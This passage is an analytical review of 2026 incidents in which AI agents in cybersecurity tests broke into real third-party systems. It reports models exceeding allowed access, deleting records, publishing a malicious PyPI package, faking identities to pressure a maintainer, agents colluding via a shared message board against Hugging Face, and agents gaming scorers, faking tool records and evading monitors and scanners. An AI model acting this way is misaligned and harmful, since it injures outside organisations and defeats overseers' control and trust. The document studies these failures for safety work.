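OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident and a much closer analysis. All four came from capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve hidden text.

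According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The prompts also didn't list which systems the models were allowed to attack.

In the earliest incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't abort its task and broke into third parties' systems. Later, in four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It recognised that the company was real, assumed that the exercise included it, and attacked it, taking credentials, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records.

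Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry most people use to install Python software. It spent most of its session trying to get an account there, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies scanning new packages for malware. One scanner leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter that company's live database. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real.

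By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident. It stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day its review began. It has since added monitors that can block actions as they happen, set requirements for outside testers, and given METR wide access for an independent investigation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real.

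Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found six harmful runs, about one in 23,500, but missed a set of transcripts that included the January run. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts from many kinds of training and testing. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents, seven runs in all, and nothing else as severe.

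Calculating a failure rate would require the number of runs in which a model had an open connection and some reason to use it. Seven in 481 million isn't that rate, because in an enormous number of those transcripts the model had no way to reach an outside system. The search is still decent evidence that Anthropic hasn't overlooked dozens of similar break-ins. It found the Mythos 5 incident again, which Anthropic's tests showed another of its monitors would have missed. The model's reasoning led that monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

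In August, Meta, another Irregular customer, confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a security flaw after Irregular mistakenly gave the model internet access. Irregular told Reuters, in a report carried by The News, that this was exactly the same fault that had affected Anthropic and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox.

### Internet access granted on purpose

AISI was comparing two simulated networks on which AI agents practise cyberattacks. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, with the developers' cyber filters turned off. A sandbox separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but AISI deliberately gave them access to the open internet so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that nobody had told the agents to avoid other uses of the internet or to avoid deceiving people.

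In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (about 3%). The actions weren't independent, because most came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and other agents later found and used accounts it had left behind.

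That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When another user publicly called the code malicious, the agent denied it. It then swapped in a new version of the harmful code while claiming to have fixed an innocent mistake, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It also sent files to real people in the hope that they, or their AI coding tools, would run them.

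The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only inside an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases and that this had depended on people being alert.

The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. Within about an hour of the alert, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. No agent had tried to break out of the sandbox. AISI worked with GitHub, where most of the behaviour had occurred, to remove what the agents had left behind. AISI now requires a specific justification for giving a test internet access and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a run.

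### What failed in each case

| What failed | Case | Limits in force | Scale | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A limit broken | OpenAI's long-running model | Sandbox without outside access; instruction to post only to Slack | One public posting, plus other unwanted actions in internal use | A result made public for good |
| A limit broken | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Separate sandboxes without direct internet access; instruction to use only the specified flaw | About 1,200 of tens of thousands of agents on the message board; about 700 in the attack | Break-in at Hugging Face, with stolen credentials, code and data; smaller intrusions elsewhere |
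| A limit missing by error | Anthropic's four incidents | None on internet access, although the prompts claimed there was no connection | 7 runs, found again in a search of about 481 million transcripts | Break-ins at several organisations; user data copied and records deleted |
| Granted access used beyond its purpose | AISI's cyber tests | Sandbox around AISI's own systems; open internet allowed | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | None found |

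The agents in the Hugging Face incident also used access they had been given. They built their first message board without breaking any limits, using a credential that OpenAI had given them for installing software. The messages then helped them break the limits that did exist.

### What each kind of failure means for the two views

The broken limits are the best evidence for the view that a model will exploit any opening it finds. OpenAI closed one route out of its package store, and agents found another within two days. Numbers helped them. Suppose each agent has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, and the company runs 20,000 agents. If they search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

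1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 86%.

If one agent finds a way out of the sandbox and can tell the others, they can all get out. A sandbox that is adequate for one session may therefore be inadequate for a very large test, even though every session has the same restrictions.

Someone who favours tight limits can fairly reply that these were not very tight. Thousands of agents shared the package store, and Saltzer and Schroeder had warned against shared mechanisms fifty years earlier. Agents that only had to install software did not need to leave anything in the store for others to read. Some of OpenAI's limits that were independent of the store worked. Its network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, and the agent got out only through the store. OpenAI also had warnings in May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and a halt at any of those points might have prevented the attack. This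 supports Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that known methods would have been enough. But the second view depends on people fixing flaws as they find them, and here they fixed the flaw but underestimated what the agents were doing with it.

In Anthropic's incidents, the prompt said the models had no internet access, and everyone involved believed it, but nothing limited the connection. The incidents therefore show how easily a company can be mistaken about having a limit in place, not whether a technical limit can contain a model. Trying to load an ordinary web page from inside the exercise would have exposed the error. The false statement may also have done harm, because it gave the models a reason to treat every real system they reached as part of the simulation. Anthropic thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly said which systems were in scope.

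These incidents also count against the strongest form of the first view, that a model will exploit *any* opening. Anthropic's internal research model stopped when it identified its target as real. Google's Gemini did the same in three similar cases that Willison (2026) relayed from a *Wall Street Journal* report. But in all of these cases the model had already broken in. Stopping limited the damage, but a company relying on containment would have wanted to prevent the intrusion.

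AISI's case is the most troubling for ordinary use because the sandbox worked as AISI had built it to. An agent with permitted internet access can reach anyone who reads a message or reviews code. AISI wanted to let agents fetch tools, and a short list of approved download sites might have been enough for that. Such a list is less useful to a customer who wants an agent to research suppliers, answer strangers' emails or contribute to public software. That customer has to allow the kind of contact that the Mythos 5 agent abused, and then rely on monitoring, the model's own restraint or the people the agent contacts.

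### How far incidents can serve as evidence

Nearly all of these cases come from cybersecurity tests that asked the models to break into systems, so breaking into the wrong one departed less from the assigned work than it would for an agent checking invoices. The main exception is the NanoGPT case, which involved ordinary research work. The cybersecurity testers had also removed safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI reports that its production instructions and harness can cut attempts to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Several of the models were never on sale, including the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and the NanoGPT model was also internal.

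The cases are also not a representative sample of what happens when models meet limits. Anthropic looked for its incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one. Google had known about its three since July but had decided not to publish them, on the grounds that Gemini had done no harm and had stopped. They came out in September only because a newspaper asked. The public record may therefore be missing incidents in which a model behaved comparatively well. There may also be incidents that nobody noticed. AISI caught its agent because the agent used an anonymity network that security software tends to flag, and a less conspicuous agent might have gone on for longer.

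On 4 August, the day AISI announced its findings, a second testing organisation also described attempts by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to compromise outside systems, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries in several outside tests. However, METR (2026) said at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Such null results deserve as much weight as the incidents, though they get much less attention.

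Counts from a fixed set of tests are more useful for estimating how common this behaviour is. In a separate set of cyber evaluations, AISI counted how often models tried to cheat by taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to complete the task. Every model did so at least sometimes, and Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a rate of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This rate covers attempts of every kind, most of them presumably far milder than an attack on a stranger. AISI's 122 runs can also support a rough estimate. The five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs between them, but a true rate of 6.6% would still produce that result about one time in twenty.

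Investigators also depend on records that agents may have altered. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained tool records that agents had faked. All the fakes they found were small and obvious tests, aimed at the automatic scorer and not at people, but subtler ones would have been harder to find. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine, and they couldn't run the internal model themselves. There was too much material to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, analyse most of it. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

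## Were those models pursuing long-range goals?

An agent that breaks into a stranger's server may be pursuing a goal that outlasts its task. It may also have a task it can't finish in any permitted way, or a habit that was rewarded in training. All three explanations could be true of one agent, but they predict different things. If the agent has a goal beyond its task, we would expect it to use its access for purposes unrelated to the test and hide this from the people in charge. If the cause is pressure from an impossible task, the behaviour should occur mostly on such tasks and stop when the agent is free to quit. If training rewarded the behaviour, milder versions should appear in the training records and probably become more common as training goes on.

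### Tasks that could not be done as intended

Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved dominated the agents' message board, making up 93% of the tasks discussed there. If the agents discussed D tasks in all, then

share of unsolved tasks discussed = 0.93 × D / 198
share of other tasks discussed = 0.07 × D / 700.

Whatever D is, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up.

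Whether models have answered a task correctly doesn't prove whether the task is possible. According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, can't be exploited through the specified flaw. If the estimate is right, models have produced correct answers to at least 70 impossible tasks, presumably by cheating.

OpenAI also gave its agents different amounts of reasoning, in some cases far more than its products allow. The more reasoning an agent could do, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the message board. Some of this increase would be expected even if the agent's willingness to break rules never changed, because an agent that works longer has more time to come across the board. If its chance of doing so is 1% in each hour of work, the chance is about 10% after ten hours and 63% after a hundred.

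But an impossible task was not enough to produce the behaviour. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved task. Only about 1,200 agents used the board, so most of those 4,400 never did, though some may not have found it.

Simulated tests at Anthropic suggest that the model matters too. An automated auditor gave eight models tasks in software engineering, data work and system operations that they couldn't complete without probing or crossing a sandbox boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The auditor adapts to each model, so the conditions weren't identical, but differences in the tasks are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

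The January incident with an early version of Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of task pressure. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task was impossible and gave the command to abort. The command failed because Anthropic had set up the harness incorrectly. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it looked for other ways to reach its target and broke into a third party's machine. A working abort command would probably have prevented the break-in. A model that wanted outside access for its own purposes would have had little reason to keep trying to quit.

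Pressure can also come from one blocked step in a task that is otherwise going well. For example, the NanoGPT contest's rules conflicted with the model's instructions about where to post.

### Habits that training had rewarded

OpenAI reviewed millions of its models' past attempts at tasks, including those from the training of the research model that drove most of the Hugging Face attack. It found that agents had sometimes been rewarded for getting past the limits of a task.

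In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. It found a way to reach the hidden copy and submitted that instead. In another, an agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent gave itself administrator powers on the machine and changed the time. Both agents earned reward, so training made these behaviors more likely. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but says it has too many tasks to guarantee that each one has an intended solution.

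This kind of probing became more common over one of the research model's training runs. Other cheating also rose, though most of it involved finding answers on public websites or in earlier versions of a project. One would expect this rise if a trait spreads because it appears in successful attempts, but a model that was simply getting better at finding flaws could show the same rise. A few rewarded examples aren't enough to show how much of it the reward caused.

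The training records also help explain the message board. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool left notes on shared systems, often as a memory aid, and other agents found the notes and started to cooperate. Over the run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as passing on data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. The research model had also been in training while agents had access to the first message board, so it may have had some practice by the July test.

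Anthropic uses the term "biased reasoning" for a different behaviour, interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. It looked for the origin of this behaviour and found no single root cause. A classifier flagged mild forms in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning, 1.7% midway and 2.0% late. The rate also fell for one of the four other models and stayed roughly flat for the remaining three. The most common form was arguing that the tests wouldn't check something, which appeared in 42% of flagged episodes.

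The two companies' findings are compatible because OpenAI counted actions and Anthropic counted excuses, and a model could probe increasingly often without making more excuses for it. Some tasks could also have rewarded biased reasoning despite the flat rate of excuses, since penalties on other tasks could have offset those rewards.

Anthropic's better evidence about causes comes from tasks that it left out of training. It had built some impossible tasks, in which the model met a legitimate obstacle and earned reward only by accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks, and another without them but with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic released the second version because staff found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the impossible tasks made a model lazy. It now considers leaving those tasks out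 a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

A follow-up experiment supports this. Anthropic copied a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and trained the copy on a wider range of such alignment tasks. In simulated scenarios scored for biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, the checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the copy 2.8. Because the released model and the copy started from the same checkpoint, comparing them gives better evidence about causes than tracking how a rate changes over a single run. The experiment also supports the idea that developers can reduce this kind of behaviour by rewarding a model for stopping.

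Anthropic also tested whether rewarding a model for cheating could lead to something like the Hugging Face attack. In a simplified simulation, a version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight other Claude models did. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic trained a cheating model on 80 exploitable environments and cautioned that reward hacking is not a confirmed cause of the real incidents. The experiment makes it credible that training explains the behavior of OpenAI's model, but OpenAI's own records are more direct evidence.

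### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI and the outside investigators differ about why the agents attacked. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding or stealing solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The technology newsletter Platformer first reported a different motive, then corrected it after the investigation appeared.

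The investigators had AI agents label the reasons of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. An attacker could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Attackers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials more generally | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
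| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the labelling agent had to pick one main reason for each attacker, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail, and they note that the two leading motives were often hard to separate. For example, an agent might want another agent's records because they would show how the scorer had treated that other agent.

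The timing supports the investigators' account. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that within four hours of starting the board, the agents had a confirmed way to produce the secret text for any task. The intrusion into Hugging Face came more than two days later, so another copy of the answer would have been of little use to most of the agents.

If the agents' only goal had been to get the text, they could have submitted it and stopped, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it. Højmark and colleagues changed o3's behaviour by changing its beliefs about its grader. In this case, a mistaken belief about a grader apparently kept hundreds of agents working for days.

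Neither motive extends beyond the test. Extra access can be useful for a short-range goal too, so collecting credentials doesn't show that an agent had plans for them after the test. This applies even to the 66 attackers with a broader interest in infrastructure, who may look more ambitious. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help, but hoped to find something useful and share it.

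### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some agents put their own scores at risk for the benefit of others, which an interest in their own scores can't easily explain. Some set up an automatic message to the board reporting how the scorer behaved when it checked their answer. The message could arrive only after the agent had submitted its work and stopped running, and a mistake could make the agent fail. Others agreed to shut down the program they were supposed to attack, to test whether a doctored version would replace it. If this didn't work, they couldn't finish their task. One agent volunteered to try forcing a restart of its own environment and never reported back.

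On a literal reading, an agent that sends a message for others to use after its own run has ended has an aim beyond its episode. These agents acted as if the earlier calculation about probing a sandbox included some later episodes, or other agents' episodes, as well as their own.

How much weight they gave to the others depends on what they thought they were giving up. Many believed that the scorer would fail them anyway, because they had already seen the secret text by an improper route. They called this being "poisoned". Let p be an agent's chance of passing, G the number of extra passes it expects its experiment to bring to others, and w the value it puts on another agent's pass compared with its own. It should volunteer if

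w × G > p.

Suppose an agent thinks its experiment has a 10% chance of helping 100 others to pass, so that G = 10. If it is poisoned and thinks it has a 1% chance of passing, any w above 0.001 is enough to justify the sacrifice. If it has a 50% chance of passing, w has to be above 0.05, which is 50 times as high. A poisoned agent's sacrifice is therefore very weak evidence that it cares about others.

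The transcripts contain this kind of reasoning. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run, then decided that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". Another promised to shut down its target, tried to delay the shutdown for two hours, and apparently gave in when a coordinator reminded it that it was poisoned. The agent that had invented the automatic message backed out of a riskier version, removing the device minutes before submitting. It had estimated that the experiment had a more than 10%, perhaps more than 20%, chance of ruining its run, while the benefit was under 5%.

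Agents with solvable tasks are harder to explain this way. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the overwhelming majority of agents on the board, but not all, had impossible tasks. One agent with a solvable task completed it legitimately, then confirmed to the others that their shortcut produced the right text. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents freely shared discoveries that didn't help their own tasks, and noticed none that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing. This fits poorly with Redwood Research's description of a reward-seeker that would readily inform on another copy to raise its own reward, although nobody offered these agents a reward for informing.

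A habit of cooperation carried over from training explains more of the details than a wider goal does. Agents were excited to discover one another, often joined whatever work was under way without much thought, and sometimes treated a coordinator's request as an order. The agent that had asked for a delay reasoned, "We should obey collective". If OpenAI's team training rewarded agents for a joint result, an agent could have earned reward there by giving up its own part for the good of the team. An agent with the same habit would then lose its score in a test that marks everyone separately.

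Still, the first agents to set up automatic messages did so without much prompting, and some described helping as altruistic. A general enough habit of cooperation may be no different in practice from a goal of helping other agents. The investigators found no sign that this goal extended far into the future. The help went to agents in the same test and was mostly meant to get them through it.

A group can pursue a project for longer than any of its members. Before its own run ended, the agent that started the main board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. Cotra, drawing on OpenAI's account, said that agents running a different model found the old board on 19 July and continued its work. The notes were enough to keep the project going, so none of the agents needed a long-range goal. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent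 Safety Incidents* warns that rogue groups of agents may tend to have ambitious goals. These agents used ambitious methods, but their goal was still to get a passing score.

### The search for a goal beyond the task

Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task in any of its four incidents. In each, a single model was working on its assigned exercise. Anthropic replayed parts of three incidents with altered details, which tests a model's motives better than asking the model about them.

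In replays of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model acted against the real company about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference. When a notice on the company's system forbade access, the rate fell to 23%, and nearly all of that activity was only reading. When the operator prohibited access, the rate fell to zero. Permission evidently affected the model's behavior, but the model had made almost no effort to check whether it had any.

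Mythos 5 was harder to stop. When it was about to commit to its plan, signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time. It abandoned its original route only when told unambiguously that it was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more steps since. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. Pursuit of a long-range goal shouldn't depend so heavily on how recently the model read a reminder, so the pattern looks much more like persistence.

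These tests have limits. Anthropic admits that in July it relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. When Anthropic interrupted the Mythos 5 transcript with questions about harm, the model acknowledged possible real harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when told its answer was a private note. If its statements about harm depend on who it is told will read them, its statements about its goals might too. Anthropic's assessment also left out AISI's case, in which Mythos 5 invented identities and pressed a stranger to accept harmful code. That case involved the most elaborate deception of people in any of the incidents, and an account of the model's motives would be most useful there.

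The investigators at OpenAI had a narrower remit, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They found that agents often planned to deceive the scorer and get past automatic security checks, but considered hiding from people only rarely and weakly. An agent that wanted to protect a long-range goal should have worried most about people, since they could retrain it or shut it down. On the other hand, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. A model with a hidden aim would have kept quiet, but so would one that thought reporting was somebody else's job, which is the explanation one agent gave.

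Task pressure and habits rewarded in training can explain nearly everything in these records. An impossible task could have prompted the attack, and training could have taught the models to respond that way. A goal that reached beyond the tests would add little to this explanation. It is much less certain that the models have no such goal, because a model planning years ahead would have had good reason to avoid such a conspicuous attack.

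## What does good behaviour under restriction show?

Suppose the invoice agent has worked for a year under its initial restrictions, with no network connection and no power to pay anyone. Staff have rechecked thousands of its verdicts and found only ordinary mistakes. The company now wants to let it make payments, and a manager argues that the clean record shows this is safe.

### Three explanations for a clean record

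The agent may not be inclined to misuse its position. It may be inclined to but lack the means, since it could not have moved any money if it had tried. Or it may have both the inclination and the means but not have met a situation that would trigger misuse, such as a task it can't finish by permitted steps, or news that the company plans to replace it.

The record can't separate these explanations because all of them predict it. Evidence changes the odds between two explanations only by the ratio

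P(record | one explanation) / P(record | the other).

An honest agent will almost certainly go the year without stealing, and so will a would-be thief with no access to money. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and the manager should end the year with about the same odds that the agent is honest as she started with. She has learned that the agent is good at comparing invoices and that the first setting works, but she has learned very little about what would happen at the third.

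To learn more, the company has to change the agent's conditions. It can test whether the agent is able to do the forbidden thing by ordering it to try in a safe copy of the environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to do this before a cyber evaluation. The model first looks for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. A model that fails when told to try is probably unable to do it, unless it is hiding its ability.

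The company can test the agent's disposition by giving it an easy opportunity to misbehave and seeing whether it does so unasked. In its simulation of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic made the exploits simple so that the result would depend on willingness rather than skill. None of the eight production models attacked, which is better evidence of their dispositions than a year of good behaviour without a network connection would be.

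Even a result like that applies only to the circumstances tested. Anthropic also replayed three of its incident transcripts up to just before a harmful step, then let other models take the next turn. Claude Opus 5 always declined to continue the Mythos 5 transcript, but it declined a little under half the time with the Opus 4.7 transcript and almost never with the one from the internal research model. A tester who used only the Mythos 5 transcript would have given Opus 5 a perfect score.

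Luck can also produce good behaviour. The internal research model broke off its attack when it recognised a real company, but when Anthropic replayed that moment and let the model take up to ten more actions, it backed away only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions had given it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had a 57% chance of carrying on for another hundred actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. If they are closely correlated, the model might have continued indefinitely.

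Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues separately that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe misalignment across all circumstances is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For severe misalignment limited to certain contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low. This more cautious claim seems right, since nobody can test every context.

For METR's outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training.

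### How much a few words can change

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. In such tests, research models normally run with a short, generic system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the task). With ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. In preliminary experiments with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it also fell below 1% of the baseline. Codex's standing instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

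So a model's disposition to break out depends on the setting. The finding is encouraging for customers, who use the production versions. However, OpenAI published the hundredfold reduction without the underlying rates, and it changed the harness and the instructions together, so either could account for most of the difference. If 1,200 of 20,000 agents would misbehave with the research prompt, the same reduction would still leave 12, and it took only one agent to start the message board.

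In replays of the Opus 4.7 incident, a notice forbidding access restrained the model far more than signs that the company was real. Anthropic saw the most aggressive actions, which were attempts to write data, get past a login or scan for weaknesses, in 21% of replays without the notice and 2% with it.

Opus 4.7 seems to have understood authorisation without thinking to apply that understanding. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorised to access the system, it answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had no permission. Unprompted, it raised the matter in only 1.5% of replays. For a model like this, a clear notice is an easy and effective instructed limit.

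Mythos 5 stopped only when a message explicitly stated that its target was real. In one replay with subtler evidence, it considered whether the package index was real or a very complete simulation, then wrote "proceeding regardless".

Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence correctly in other circumstances. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool output on its own, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly labelled about 1% that way. When the model admitted some chance of real harm in answer to a question, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in 7%.

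Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) found something similar in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which examined the case in which Mythos 5 had pressed a stranger to accept harmful code. In simulated replications of the original test, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other developers' models. A company therefore can't learn how an agent will behave just by asking it what would be wrong.

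Allowing a model to stop can work better than warning it. Anthropic told the internal research model in its task instructions that it could end the run without penalty if a failure in the environment had made the task impossible. In replays from the point where the model had just discovered that its target was down, it ended the run within four turns every time. In replays from a later point, after it had spent a long time considering whether the internet was real, it did so within ten turns only 40% of the time.

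The wording of a limit also matters. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first wording still applies if someone has left a connection open by mistake, as happened in Anthropic's incidents.

### Why instructions weaken over a long run

OpenAI's models might forget instructions on long runs because a language model chooses each step based on the text in its context window, which fills up as the run goes on. At the start of a task, the instruction to stay off the internet may be a large part of that text. Ten hours later, it is one sentence among thousands of commands, error messages and the model's own plans. The harness may also replace older text with a summary to save space, and the summary can omit or soften a limit.

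Mythos 5's session contained two of these summaries. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it said they might in up to 88% of its answers. By action 250 the figure was about 15%. It fell to nearly zero after the first summary, stayed there while the model published the package, and jumped to about 40% after the second summary. Someone who questioned the model early on would have got a much more candid answer than someone who asked when the harm occurred.

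Forgetting isn't the whole explanation, because an instruction can lose its effect while it is still in plain view. The full results of Anthropic's scope reminders show how quickly this happened to Mythos 5:

| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Most of the loss came after a single turn, which is hardly enough time for the model to lose track of the text. Its own continued activity seems to have kept it going. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it analysed in depth.

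A long run would put more strain on an instruction even if its effect never faded. Suppose a model breaks a limit on only one step in a thousand, and each step is independent. Over 1,880 steps, roughly the length of the Mythos 5 session, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − 0.999^1,880 ≈ 85%.

A technical limit doesn't weaken in this way, though a long run gives the model more time to find a flaw in it.

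After OpenAI trained its long-running model to retain instructions, the model stayed aligned through longer runs. Improving its results on tests built from earlier failures also led to safer behaviour in actual use. This is good evidence that developers can reduce the problem. But better memory helps only if the model would follow the instructions it remembers. The model that disguised a credential to get it past a scanner also wrote that the scanner was there to stop it. A model with a long-range goal could likewise remember a limit perfectly and use that knowledge to avoid getting caught.

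A company could also have the harness repeat the limit before every important action, when a reminder has the most effect. At Mythos 5's rate, this would still fail one time in ten, so it would be a poor substitute for a technical limit on actions such as deleting records.

### Do newer models behave better?

In a replay, each model starts in the middle of another model's misconduct, so Anthropic also built a hacking exercise in which an automated auditor simulates the internet and the people on it. A model can solve the exercise only by going outside its stated scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted a malicious package or similar trap, deceived a person, or broke into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did at least one of these in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

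The fall is large, but it is measured from Mythos 5, which did unusually badly. The older Opus and Sonnet models in the same test scored between 21% and 39%, and Sonnet 5 scored 12%. So the two newest models are roughly back at the level of their predecessors, at least on this measure.

Added alignment training, such as impossible tasks that reward a model for stopping, may explain the fall. It reduced biased reasoning in the copy of Mythos 5 that Anthropic trained further. Opus 5's average score for biased reasoning also fell during its own reinforcement learning, from about 4.4 early in training to 1.7 near the end, on the same scale from 1 (best) to 10. These experiments measured how the models reasoned, not how often they took harmful actions, so the link to the 31% and 33% is plausible but indirect. Anthropic also suspects that removing training tasks that rewarded cheating helped, but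 it hasn't separated the two effects.

Anthropic has doubts about the test. The auditor actively tries to draw out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. Anthropic also doesn't know how often models face an impossible task and unclear authorisation in real work. Its most serious doubt is that, in every severely harmful run, the model correctly believed that something about the situation was fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors.

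The newer models concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and were less likely to do serious harm when they did conclude this. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. Improved training would mean that their disposition has changed, but if they behaved better because they were aware of being evaluated, the tests may not have presented the circumstances in which they would misbehave.

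A model that suspects a test may behave well in order to pass, or badly because nothing real seems to be at stake. In Anthropic's exercise, Opus 5 did harm while believing the situation was fake, so 31% may overstate what it would do to a target it knew was real. But the Mythos 5 incident happened on the real internet, which the model called a simulation throughout. A model that is careful only with things it considers real can still do real harm when it misjudges what is real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore seem right to advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

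### Can anyone test such an agent safely?

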